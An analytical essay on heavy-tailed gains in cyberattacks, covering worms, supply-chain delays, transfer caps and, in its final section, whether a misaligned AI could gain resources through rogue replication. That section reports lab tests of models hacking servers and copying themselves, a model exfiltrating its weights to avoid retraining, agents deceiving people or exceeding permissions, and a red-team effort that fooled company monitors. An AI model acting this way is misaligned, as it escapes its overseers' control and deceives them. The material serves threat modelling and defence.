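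Compounding produces the same percentage growth every year, but with growth like t^(1/b), the percentage falls over time. In the example, it falls from 155% in the second year to about 14% in the eleventh. Telling the two patterns apart takes a long record, because one giant gain can obscure the difference for years.

Researchers have disagreed over this problem in real data. In *Hype and Heavy Tails*, Edwards and colleagues used a statistical model to study 2,253 American data breaches made public between 2005 and 2015, and found no increase in either their size or their frequency. Yearly averages seemed to show breaches growing since 2013, but the trend was not obvious in monthly averages.

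Two other studies found real growth. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (2015) concluded that large breaches had become larger. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found a clear upward trend in breaches caused by hacking and none in those with other causes. These results conflict with those of Edwards and colleagues, who found no trend in malicious breaches. Experts with thousands of events disagree about whether sizes are rising, so a defender with a dozen observations of one attacker is unlikely to be able to distinguish compounding from luck.

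### Caps, clusters and defenders who learn

The model so far puts no cap on a gain, although a victim's assets limit what an attacker can take. If the cap is below the threshold, a single jump cannot cross it. *First-Exit Time Analysis for Truncated Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems* (Wang and Rhee, 2026) analyzes capped jumps, motivated by the training of neural networks, where engineers often limit the size of each adjustment. In the simplest case, the number of big jumps needed to cross the threshold is the distance to it divided by the cap, rounded up.

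The typical waiting time therefore changes in steps. With a threshold of 1,000, two jumps are needed whether the cap is 900 or 600, but lowering it to 450 raises the number to three. *Large Deviations and Metastability Analysis for Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems* (2024) reports simulations in which a capped process stayed close to its normal path except for two large jumps that carried it out of its starting region.

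A cap on the size of each jump can be very effective if it forces the attacker to make a second jump before defenders undo the first. Suppose no gain in the worked example can exceed 600, and each gain lasts only until the end of the following month. The attacker then needs two large gains in successive months. With b = 0.74, this happens about once in 600 years, compared with once in 14 years without the cap.

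However, caps can change. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches* found that a maximum breach size existed and was rising. By 2019, there had been breaches of more than a billion records, and *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework* put the maximum in the tens of billions. An exchange's cap also rises whenever its customers deposit more money or prices go up.

Time can limit how much an attacker can use. Vezzani and colleagues extended the principle to a random walk in which longer jumps take more time, so the walker's speed limits how far it can get in a given time. Similarly, a thief who can launder $34 million a day has at most about $1 billion to spend after a month, however much they stole.

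Real compromises are also not independent. Edwards and colleagues found that the daily number of breaches varied far more than it would if breaches came independently at a constant rate. This could be because different groups work at different rates, or because companies choose the same days to announce bad news.

One attack may also lead to others. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) represents this with a Hawkes process, in which each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. Clustering matters most when a cap makes two gains necessary. If one large gain makes another in the next month ten times more likely, the 600-year wait in the capped example falls to about 60 years.

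Later gains can also depend on the size of an earlier one. In Höll and Barkai's model, each step carries over a fraction of the step before, much as credentials stolen in one large intrusion might lead to several smaller ones. The big jump still dominates, but the later gains amplify it. If the fraction is one half, the later gains eventually add up to the size of the jump itself, so a jump of 500 is enough to reach 1,000. In the example without a cap, this shortens the average wait from 14 years to about eight.

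Dependence between attackers can help or hurt the defender. If 100 attackers rely on the same software flaw, one patch may stop them all, so the defender in effect faces far fewer than 100 independent threats. But until the patch arrives, many of them may succeed in the same week.

Defenders also learn, so λ and b may change over time. If defenders cut the attacker's success rate by 10% every year indefinitely, an attacker with b = 0.74 has about a 50% chance of ever making a thousandfold gain. If defenders never learned, the attacker would be certain to make one eventually.

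Quicker responses can do more than this, because slow ones may be producing part of the heavy tail. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models software flaws that attract a growing number of attackers until defenders discover and patch them. In its main model, the average number of successful attacks per flaw is finite only if the attackers' growth rate is lower than both the discovery rate and the patching rate, after allowing for the queue of other flaws. Otherwise, each flaw still leads to a finite number of attacks, but a few that go unpatched for an unusually long time make the average infinite.

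The same mechanism can generate a power law out of ordinary compounding. Suppose that a gain grows at rate κ until defenders find the intrusion, and that they find it at a constant rate δ. The chance that it grows more than y-fold is then

P(e^(κT) > y) = y^(−δ/κ)

where T is the time until discovery. The tail exponent is δ/κ, so b = 0.74 would mean that intrusions grow about 1.35 times as fast as defenders find them. If defenders doubled their speed, b would rise to 1.48 and the wait for a thousandfold gain would go from 14 years to about 2,300.

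This remedy would not have helped Bybit, where the thieves took everything in the wallet at once. When the heavy tail comes from the victim's size, finding intruders sooner can prevent some thefts but does not change b for those that succeed.

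## How much time does a jump take from defenders, and what limits its size?

A resource jump deprives defenders of the time the attacker would otherwise have needed to grow by the same amount. An attacker who has 100 machines and doubles that number every six months saves nine doublings, or four and a half years, by jumping to 50,000 overnight. A fast-spreading program might save only a few hours, but defenders may have had only those hours to stop it.

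The best evidence of how much time a jump takes from defenders comes from the network worms of the early 2000s, because researchers recorded the worms' spread and simulated how quickly defenders would have had to react.

### What a head start is worth

In July 2001 a worm called Code Red infected almost 360,000 web servers in fourteen hours. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described its spread with the logistic equation:

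da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and K is the number of other machines that each infected machine finds and infects per hour at the start. This is IBM's epidemic equation without the removal term, because it assumes that infected machines stay infected.

If the worm starts with a share a₀, the time it needs to infect half of the machines is

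t = ln((1 − a₀)/a₀) / K

Code Red's traffic fitted a model in which each infected machine initially infects 1.8 others per hour (K = 1.8). Starting from one of 100,000 vulnerable machines, a worm with that rate infects half of them in 6.4 hours and stays below 1% for the first 3.8. Starting from 10,000 of them, it reaches half in 1.2 hours.

A worm's author can skip the slow early phase of its spread by identifying likely victims before release, a technique Staniford and colleagues called a "hit list." A jump that multiplies a small foothold by F has the same effect and saves about ln(F)/K, here a little over five hours.

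The time a jump saves depends on how fast the worm would spread without it. Code Red switched itself off after a day and became active again on 1 August, when its rate of spread, K, was only about 0.7 because owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers. The Slammer worm of January 2003 spread much faster. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) report in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds.

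| Worm | Time to half, from 1 in 100,000 | Time to half, from 10,000 in 100,000 | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | 6.4 hours | 1.2 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Code Red, August 2001 | 16.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 13.3 hours |
| Slammer, January 2003 | 2.4 minutes | 27 seconds | 1.9 minutes |

A head start takes the most time from defenders when the attacker's ordinary growth is slow. Defenders who need two hours to react could catch the July worm early if it started from one machine, but would be too late if it started from 10,000. They would be too late against Slammer in either case.

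### How fast did containment have to be?

*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated a worm like Code Red spreading among 360,000 vulnerable machines. Each infected machine tried ten random internet addresses per second. After a fixed reaction time, every uninfected machine received notice of the infection and began to block it. A defence counted as fully effective if it held the worm to 1% of the vulnerable machines for 24 hours in 95% of the simulated outbreaks.

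Blacklisting, which blocked the address of each infected machine, had to react within 20 minutes. Content filtering, which blocked any message containing the worm's code, had up to two hours to react because a single warning was enough to stop every copy.

The 20-minute figure follows from simple arithmetic. The internet had about 4.3 billion addresses, so an infected machine that tries ten a second finds one of the 360,000 vulnerable machines about every 20 minutes. If defenders block it sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other machine on average. In the growth-rate model's terms, removal then outpaces growth, and the outbreak dies out.

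That comparison does not apply when the attacker has prepared a large enough start. One per cent of 360,000 machines is 3,600, so an attacker who begins with 10,000 has passed the limit before anyone can react. Fast blacklisting would still stop the outbreak eventually, but it could not reduce the starting number.

Faster worms left defenders much less time. To hold a worm making 100 attempts per second to 10% of the machines, they had to start blacklisting within three minutes or filtering within 18. At 1,000 attempts per second, even filtering had to start within about two minutes.

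Luck also affected how far the worm spread. After four hours without any defence, the simulated Code Red had infected 55% of the machines on average, but more than 80% in the worst 5% of outbreaks, because a few early attempts happened to find victims. A defence designed for the average outbreak would therefore have failed regularly.

These reaction times all assume everybody takes part. When only three-quarters of customer networks filtered, with a two-hour reaction time, the worm could still reach more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filtering by the 40 largest internet providers held it below 5%, since most traffic passed through them. But at 100 attempts per second, even the 100 largest providers could not hold the worm below 18%, however quickly they reacted. Their filters covered 98.9% of the paths between vulnerable machines, and the worm spread along the rest.

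The Slammer worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and at least 75,000 in all, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). Many sites began blocking it within an hour. Conditions for blocking were nearly ideal, because the worm was easy to recognise and little important traffic used the same channel. Blocking reduced congestion but did not limit the spread, which was almost complete by the time blocking began.

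A worm could spread even faster than Slammer did. *The math behind Flash Worms* cites a 2004 simulation, by several of the same researchers, in which a worm with a complete list of its victims infected 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. No human organisation can react in that time, and a warning could hardly cross the internet faster than the worm.

### Slower growth or smaller steps

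Some defences lower the growth rate, and others limit how much an attacker can gain from one compromise. Throttling lowers the growth rate by restricting how often each computer may contact new addresses. According to *Internet Quarantine*, it can slow a worm by up to a factor of ten if every computer uses it, though growth remains exponential. At that maximum, the 6.4 hours for Code Red would become 64, and the 1.2 hours for a worm that starts with 10,000 machines would become 12. The same defence therefore adds about 58 hours in the first case but only 11 in the second.

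Throttling would not have helped against SolarWinds' tainted update, because customers downloaded it themselves. In such cases, defenders need to cap what one compromise can reach or take, for example at a fixed amount of money or a fixed part of a network. A waiting period can also serve as a cap, if defenders usually discover a bad release before most people can install it.

### Waiting before installing new versions

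An installation delay, often called a dependency cooldown, makes a developer's tools ignore any package version newer than a set age. A malicious version is still available, but it reaches only people who don't wait.

The programmer William Woodruff argued for these delays in November 2025, after examining ten prominent supply-chain attacks from the previous two years. In eight of them, the attacker had less than a week before discovery, according to Andrew Nesbitt's *package managers need to cool down* (2026). Brockmeier's *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (2026) reports Woodruff's conclusion that waiting seven days would cut exposure by 80–90%. The XZ Utils backdoor, one of the ten, would have outlasted the delay.

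A later count gives an even better result for delaying installation, although it covers only attacks that used stolen credentials. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 such incidents with 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day delay would have kept out 36 of the 41 releases, and a seven-day delay would have kept out 40. In March 2026 an attacker published malicious versions of axios, a package with more than 100 million weekly downloads, and researchers found them after about three hours. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) calculates that a 12-hour delay would have blocked them. Datadog sells security software, but that doesn't affect when the versions were published and found.

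These results assume that people use the delay and that it has no exceptions. Half of the organisations Datadog studied had used at least one package version within a day of its release. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's automatic updating tool. Only 135 (9%) turned on its delay in the first ten months.

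Defaults may change this faster than persuasion. The package manager pnpm has applied a one-day delay by default since April 2026, while npm's setting was still off by default that July, according to blog.stephane-robert.info. But Santos-Grueiro notes that pnpm's default is loose, because it installs a newer version anyway if no older one fits the project's requirements.

### Does waiting do more harm than good?

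The most serious objection is that delays also hold back security fixes. *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* estimates the cost for a service that learns of 25 flaws a year in its packages and would otherwise install each fix within a day. An eight-day delay adds seven days per flaw:

25 × 7 = 175 extra days of exposure to known flaws per year

The same calculation assumes that a malicious release threatens the service once every ten years, and that the delay lowers the chance of installing it from 34% to 20%. The delay therefore prevents one compromise every 69 years, which is worthwhile only if a compromise does at least as much harm as about 12,000 days of exposure to a known flaw. By this estimate, most teams should wait no more than a day, but companies that handle payments or hold cryptocurrency should wait much longer.

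The result depends heavily on how often a team installs updates. A team that updates once a week, at a random time, has about a 2% chance of updating during a given three-hour window, so a delay would protect it from very few attacks of that length. A build server that fetches the newest versions every hour would almost certainly install the malicious one. If a delay stopped nearly all such attacks, it would prevent about one compromise every ten years, and the break-even figure would fall to about 2,000 days.

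The harm from late fixes is also uncertain. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that about 83% of vulnerabilities in npm packages had a fix before anyone published the flaw. Part of a delay may therefore pass before most attackers know about the flaw, though a skilled attacker can sometimes work it out from the fix. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which covers Java packages, found that projects usually don't install the fix before the flaw is published, because they follow their routine update schedule. A project that already takes a month to update loses little from a seven-day rule.

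Teams can make exceptions for urgent fixes. codenote.pages.dev's *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates* describes a team that temporarily exempted packages from its one-day delay on new releases to repair a flaw in React, a widely used web library. What counts as urgent should depend on the judgment of the person installing the software or on an independent list of known flaws, not on the publisher, because a thief with the publisher's account could mark a malicious release as urgent.

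Another objection is that a delay helps only because somebody else installs the bad version first. Cal Paterson's *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (2026) describes these early users as "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers". If everyone waited a week, discovery might come a week later. Woodruff replied on Lobsters that security companies scan new releases for profit, and that scanners found the Trivy and LiteLLM compromises without relying on victims' reports. This answers much of the objection for code that scanners can recognise. But Datadog expects patient attackers to write code that does nothing until the delay is over, and waiting will not help against such code unless somebody reads it in the meantime.

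### Releasing updates in stages

A publisher or registry can impose the wait for everyone. Paterson proposes an upload queue, where a new version can be inspected for some days before general release. Scott Takes' *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* recommends releasing each version to a growing share of users.

Suppose a registry offered each new version to a random 1% of users on the first day and to everyone afterwards. Of the 41 malicious releases Santos-Grueiro studied, the 36 that disappeared within a day could have reached at most 1% of users. But the other 99% would also wait a day for security fixes, unless the registry made exceptions.

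Staging works much less well if discovery depends on ordinary users. If a hundredth as many people run the software, it takes a hundred times as long on average for one of them to notice a fault. The first group therefore needs scanners or unusually attentive testers.

Debian has such testers, and the XZ Utils backdoor is the best evidence that staging can work. New packages normally wait two to ten days before they move from Debian's unstable branch to its testing branch. Nobody detected the backdoor during that wait, but Freund found it on a test system before it reached a finished release. Staging would probably have done little against SUNBURST, because most users had nothing to notice.

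A company can also stage updates itself by installing them on a tenth of its computers first. *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* favours this over a fixed delay because the company can watch how the new version behaves in its own systems. Those first computers are still at risk, so they should not include the ones that hold the most valuable keys.

### Limits on transfers and signatures

An exchange can cap a theft by limiting how much money can leave in a given time. If a wallet holds B, the limit is L per hour and defenders need R hours to stop the transfers, then

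loss ≤ the smaller of B and L × R

The Binance thieves moved money for almost four hours. With a firm limit of $100 million an hour, they could have taken about $400 million instead of $6.34 billion.

The limit has to apply at a point the thief can't avoid, which at Binance means the signing service or a program on the blockchain rather than the withdrawal system. It would also have to cover standing permissions. If customers want to withdraw more than the limit in an hour, some must wait, which could start a panic about whether the exchange has their money. Keeping less in the hot wallets also caps the loss, but it requires more frequent transfers from offline wallets.

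In independent signing, a second person or system checks a transfer without relying on the first one's equipment. Bybit's signers had no such check, but a separate program that decoded the instruction could have shown them what they were approving. An independent check also takes time, and if both systems share a supplier, the same intrusion may compromise both.

The strongest evidence comes from a case outside cryptocurrency, the Bangladesh theft. The thieves needed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which they did not control, to carry out their orders, and it blocked most of them.

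Package registries now offer something similar. With npm's staged publishing, a maintainer must approve each release with a second proof of identity before anyone can install it, according to The Hacker News' *npm Adds 2FA-Gated Publishing and Package Install Controls Against Supply Chain Attacks* (2026). This rule would probably have stopped the six of Santos-Grueiro's 12 incidents in which the attacker held only a publishing token. In the other six, the attacker controlled the maintainer's whole account and might have been able to approve the release.

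Like delays, automatic checks on who published a release can hold back security fixes. An optional pnpm rule refuses any version with weaker proof of origin than an earlier version had. Santos-Grueiro found that it would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, but the attackers could have passed the check in 15 of those cases by adding their own proof. The rule also blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. Fourteen of those failures came from one genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

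### Dividing networks and varying software

Segmentation divides a network into parts that can exchange only certain kinds of traffic, so an intruder in one part cannot freely enter the rest. If the barriers hold, the intruder gains no more than one segment. This kind of barrier protected the SolarWinds customers whose Orion servers had no internet access.

The barriers often have gaps, and the *Internet Quarantine* simulations suggest that a fast worm can get through even small ones. Staniford and colleagues describe at least five ways in which the Nimda worm of September 2001 spread, including email, which many firewalls let through. Once past the firewall, it spread widely inside. Every permitted connection is a possible gap, but blocking one may stop people from doing their work. Network management software such as Orion is especially hard to confine.

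Software diversity limits an intrusion's reach because a flaw or tainted update affects only the machines that run a particular product. The return of Code Red in August 2001 gives a rough measure of the effect. Patches had made most of the servers immune, which reduced the number of targets just as running different products would have. The worm had less than 40% as many targets as before, and its growth rate fell from 1.8 to 0.7 per hour.

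Product diversity changes the size of a jump more than it changes the average loss. Suppose one product runs on every machine and has a 1% chance of compromise each year. If five products with the same risk each run on a fifth of the machines, the expected share of machines compromised is still 1% a year. But if the containment threshold is 30% of the machines, an attacker must compromise two products in the same year to reach it, which has about a 0.1% chance instead of 1%.

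This assumes that the products fail independently. Many Linux distributions shared the XZ compression library, so an organisation that ran two of them could still have had the same backdoor in both. Diversity also means more products to maintain, and smaller suppliers may have weaker defences. A small user base doesn't provide much protection by itself. Moore and colleagues estimated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of 20,000 machines in under an hour.

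### Can faster detection replace a cap?

When the harm takes minutes, faster detection after the attack begins can reduce it but usually can't replace a cap. The Binance thieves took roughly $300 million a minute in the first 20 minutes, so the exchange would still have lost about $1.5 billion if it had stopped every transfer within five minutes. At Bybit, one approved instruction was enough, which left defenders even less to interrupt.

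Detection before the decisive step helps far more, because the weeks or months of preparation give defenders a chance to prevent the theft. But Binance discovered the first infected computer, and that did not stop the attackers. Relying on early detection means having to stop every attempt, while a cap limits how much attackers can gain even from attempts that nobody notices.

Moore and colleagues concluded from the Slammer worm that defenders needed automatic responses. These can be fast enough, but they also act on false alarms, and blocking a busy service by mistake can do more damage than a worm. An automatic rule that refuses large transfers before they leave also, in effect, caps the size of a jump.

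But a cap is not enough without detection. At $100 million an hour, an undetected thief could still take Binance's $6.34 billion in about 63 hours. The cap spreads a large jump over time, so defenders can respond before it is complete.

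## Could a misaligned AI system with a small foothold gain resources this way?

In laboratory tests, AI models have broken into servers, installed working copies of a model on them, and taken millions of dollars from simulated financial programs. As of August 2026, no AI system was confirmed to have done any of this on its own initiative outside a test. A misaligned system could in principle gain as much from one compromise as a human thief, because the size of the gain depends mostly on the victim. But it would then have to use the gain to run copies of itself, which requires specialised chips that other people control.

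### Growing one copy at a time

The best-known account of how an AI system might spread outside human control describes a gradual process. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published it in November 2024 as *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, lists the steps, which each copy can then repeat: the system makes money, acquires computing power, installs copies of itself there, and adapts when something blocks it.

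Rental prices give a rough idea of what this compounding growth requires. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) puts the cost of renting an A100, a chip that can run a small but capable model, at $1 to $2 an hour. At $2, a copy that rents its own chip has to earn $48 a day to keep running and $96 to pay for a second copy as well. If copies average $40 a day, the population shrinks even when nobody is trying to shut it down.

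Critics expect defenders to keep such a population small. They argue that defenders may struggle to stop the crimes that bring in money but can more easily stop the purchase of computing power. More copies also leave more traces. An escaped system would have far fewer chips than the company that built it, so it would fall behind each new generation of models unless something slowed the companies down.

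Some people argue that even a small rogue system could be hard to eliminate. Shops sell gaming chips to anyone, and some firms rent out powerful servers with few identity checks. A system might also pay people to buy chips, or split itself into dozens of groups that share no accounts. Some who argue this still expect the world to keep rogue systems away from most chips, so they are predicting that a small population survives. IBM's epidemic equation can produce this result when growth (g) only slightly exceeds removal (c). If g is 5% above c, the infection levels off at about 5% of the machines.

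The fictional *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* is much less reassuring, with about 100,000 rogue systems at large by November 2026. Nothing like this has been seen in reality. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (August 2026) describes controlled tests in which agents tried to avoid shutdown and, in a few cases, tried to copy themselves to another machine. It found no confirmed incidents outside such tests. A few copies could have escaped notice, but probably not 100,000, which at $48 a day each would use about $1.75 billion worth of computing a year, nearly as much as North Korean hackers stole in 2025.

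AI abilities have moved closer to what this scenario requires than the number of rogue copies has. In August 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* noted that GPT-5 could complete software tasks of about two and a quarter hours half the time, while autonomous replication was thought to require the ability to handle tasks lasting weeks. By the following spring, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents were finishing software projects that take experts days or weeks, at least where progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and predicting an opponent's actions, all of which a rogue AI would need.

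### Turning money into copies

A single compromise could give an AI system money, hijacked machines, cloud credentials or the weights of a stronger model, which are the numbers that model learned in training and are needed to run it. The system would face a different obstacle in turning each of these into more running copies.

| What the system gains | What it still needs | How defenders can cut it off |
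|---|---|---|
| Money | Someone who will sell or rent it chips | Freeze the money or refuse the sale |
| Hijacked machines | Suitable chips in those machines | Clean or unplug each machine |
| Cloud credentials | Very little, until somebody notices | Cancel the credential and close the account |
| Weights of a stronger model | Chips to run them | Restrict access to chips, since nobody can recall the weights |

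Money looks like the most flexible of these. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says the best openly available models are about one terabyte, which would fill the memory of 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. In practice, that probably means two eight-chip servers. Air and colleagues' prices imply up to $4 an hour for each H100, a faster chip than the A100, so two servers would cost up to about $560,000 a year.

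| Theft | Retained gain | Copies of a small model it could run for a year | Copies of a top open model it could run for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Wallet | $8.5 million | 490 | 15 |
| Bitfinex, in 2016 | $72 million | 4,100 | 130 |
| Bybit | $1.4 billion | 80,000 | 2,500 |
| Binance | At most $3.49 billion | 200,000 | 6,200 |

These numbers apply only if the thief can spend everything at ordinary prices. One copy of a model can also work on many tasks at once, so the number of copies understates how much work they could do.

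The Binance money would rent about 100,000 H100s for a year. Barnett estimates that training one of the most advanced models may take between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. The largest theft on record, converted without any loss, would therefore give a rogue system roughly as many chips as one very large training run uses. A system that started with ten chips would then have about 10,000 times as many, but the companies trying to contain it would still have far more.

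A real conversion would lose much of this. A supplier would probably question an unknown customer before renting them 100,000 chips. An AI system would also have to either find launderers like those who work with TraderTraitor and trust them not to keep the money, or buy directly from suppliers who accept cryptocurrency.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) considers agents that hold cryptocurrency wallets and cannot be shut down. A wallet helps an AI system because opening one requires no bank account or identity document, but it doesn't protect funds from being frozen, whether a person or an AI system holds the keys. After the KelpDAO theft, the thieves left about $75 million on Arbitrum, whose security council froze it, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026).

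### Turning machines and accounts into copies

A hijacked computer is useful for running a model only if it has the right chips, and few computers do. Suppose an AI system repeats the intrusion from the opening example and gains access to 50,000 machines through a software update. If one in 1,000 has a suitable chip, the AI system gets 50 running copies. The other machines might still store inactive copies of the weights, since the largest model that Air and colleagues copied takes up about 119 gigabytes.

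Air and colleagues instructed models to break into a test server and install a complete working model there, with the software it needs to act as an agent. Qwen3.6-27B, a freely available model that runs on a single A100, succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts, not counting those in which it refused. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, but it installed a Qwen model rather than a copy of itself because only Anthropic has Claude's weights. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 6%.

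In a further demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B received one instruction on a machine in Canada and copied itself to a server in the United States. The new copy then copied itself to a server in Finland, and that copy reached a fourth machine, in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help. An earlier benchmark, RepliBench (2025), tested such steps only separately.

The conditions were very favourable. Every target had a suitable chip, one simple flaw and no defences, and the researchers told the model where to find it. They also told it to make the copy, so the experiment measured models' ability to do this without testing whether they would choose to.

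Low success rates would not by themselves stop the population of copies from growing. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. A copy that made one attempt an hour for ten days would make 240 attempts. At a 6% success rate, which they measured at the third step of another chain, it would leave about 14 successors, far more than the population needs to grow. But each attempt would require a different reachable server with suitable chips and a flaw the model can exploit. Air and colleagues think finding such servers is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

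Cloud credentials could remove this bottleneck, because one account may control many suitable chips. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) noted that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to get cloud computing. A stolen credential avoids the check because the account's owner has already passed it. Stolen cloud keys can also outlast other stolen credentials, as they did after Shai-Hulud.

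However, a cloud company can see which account is using its chips and can stop all of them at once, and the account's owner will notice the bill. If a stolen account ran 100 A100s for three days, the system would get 7,200 GPU-hours, worth about $14,000. It would keep nothing afterwards unless it had used those three days to earn money or install copies of itself elsewhere.

### Stealing a stronger model

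Stolen weights are the hardest gain to reverse because defenders can't delete copies they haven't found, whereas they can freeze stolen coins or cancel stolen passwords. Barnett points out that ordinary training already creates many copies of a model on many chips, and that nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy has been deleted.

Stolen weights make each of the attacker's existing chips more productive without adding any chips, as the difference between 6% and 81% for two versions of Claude suggests. In the model with jumps, the theft would leave the attacker's holdings x unchanged but raise both the growth rate g and the rate λ at which compromises succeed. A defender who counted rogue machines would see no change on the day of the theft.

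A misaligned system that stole a stronger model would also face a problem that human thieves don't, because the stolen model might not share its goals. If the system filled its chips with copies of that model, it might be handing its resources to a rival. It could avoid this by running only copies of itself, but they would have the same weaknesses it does.

### How good are AI systems at breaking in?

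Breaking into a well-defended system usually takes skill in finding a flaw and developing an exploit, which is a working way to take advantage of it. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* identifies elite exploit development as the main technical bottleneck for worms that destroy data. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made this much harder, and states have carried out the recent major attacks.

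Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, made its clearest advance in exploit development. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks and placed the model around seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulated network, the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. But the institute could not determine whether the model could meaningfully harm well-defended systems, as the journalist Tom Quinn reported.

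Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. In April, 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 level, and in May they recorded 262% more. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to search for flaws, so the increase may come partly from more searching. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

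An AI system's jump in resources depends more on the value of what it can break into than on its test scores. Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured this value in a project with Anthropic published in December 2025. They used smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency on a blockchain, and had AI agents attack simulated copies of 405 that real thieves had robbed. On contracts robbed after the models' training data ended, three models together took $4.6 million in simulation, and two flaws accounted for 92% of that sum. The amount a flaw yielded depended mainly on how much the contract held and had no meaningful connection with how complicated the flaw was. The gains of AI attackers therefore appear to have the same heavy tail as those of human attackers, and for the same reason.

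These contracts were all known to be vulnerable. To see what an attacker might earn without that knowledge, Xiao and colleagues ran two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in all. The cheaper model cost $3,476 to run, for a gain ratio of about 1.06. The $218 profit would pay to run one copy of a small model on an A100 for four and a half days.

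An average like this can be misleading when a few rare gains are far larger than the rest. In November 2025 a human thief took more than $120 million from Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading application, through a single flaw. Checking each contract cost only $1.22, so one find of that size would pay for nearly 100 million checks. An AI system that searches for years at a small profit or loss might therefore look contained until it finds a flaw that valuable.

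Models have improved since then. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview exploited every flaw in the same benchmark that Anthropic tested it on. *CyberChainBench* (June 2026) credits DeepSeek V4, a much cheaper model, with $44.7 million in profits on its own set of past flaws. Within a single attack, agents often made nothing for a long time and then took nearly all the available money in a few steps. But simulations have no defenders who freeze the money, and honest researchers can run the same search. Xiao and colleagues found two new flaws, and an independent researcher rescued the money from one first, while a thief took about $1,000 through the other four days later.

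Evidence from real thefts is weaker. In April 2026 North Korean groups stole $577 million from two cryptocurrency projects, Drift and KelpDAO. TRM Labs wrote that its analysts "have begun to speculate" that the thieves were using AI. Its investigator Nick Carlsen thought AI use was highly likely, according to The Next Web's *AI gave North Korean hackers a $600 million month* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reported that the thieves "appear to have used" AI. All three statements go back to TRM Labs, which inferred AI use from the attacks' sophistication.

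Even if the inference is right, people did much of the work. The Drift theft followed months of contact that included face-to-face meetings with the project's employees, which no AI system could have attended. The Next Web also describes a test by the investment firm a16z in which an AI always found the flaw but could not fully design a profitable theft without human help. The April thefts are therefore some evidence that AI makes skilled thieves more productive, but very little that an AI system could have carried out such thefts alone.

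### Rogue agents inside an AI company

A misaligned system might start inside an AI company rather than on a rented server. These companies use their own models as agents, with access to code, credentials and large numbers of chips. An agent in that position would not need to steal money to pay for computing. It would also already have the kind of trusted connections that the Binance thieves gained by hijacking an internal AI tool.

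METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (May 2026) examined whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR had access to the companies' best internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

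The evidence on motive is mixed. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power. In one artificial scenario, cited by Air and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials after researchers had trained it on documents suggesting that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%.

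METR also tested the defences by having one of its researchers work inside Anthropic for several weeks, posing as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort, but monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost at once. The best models at the time needed to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so monitors could read the equivalent of those notes. METR therefore thought a model would find it very hard to do the same.

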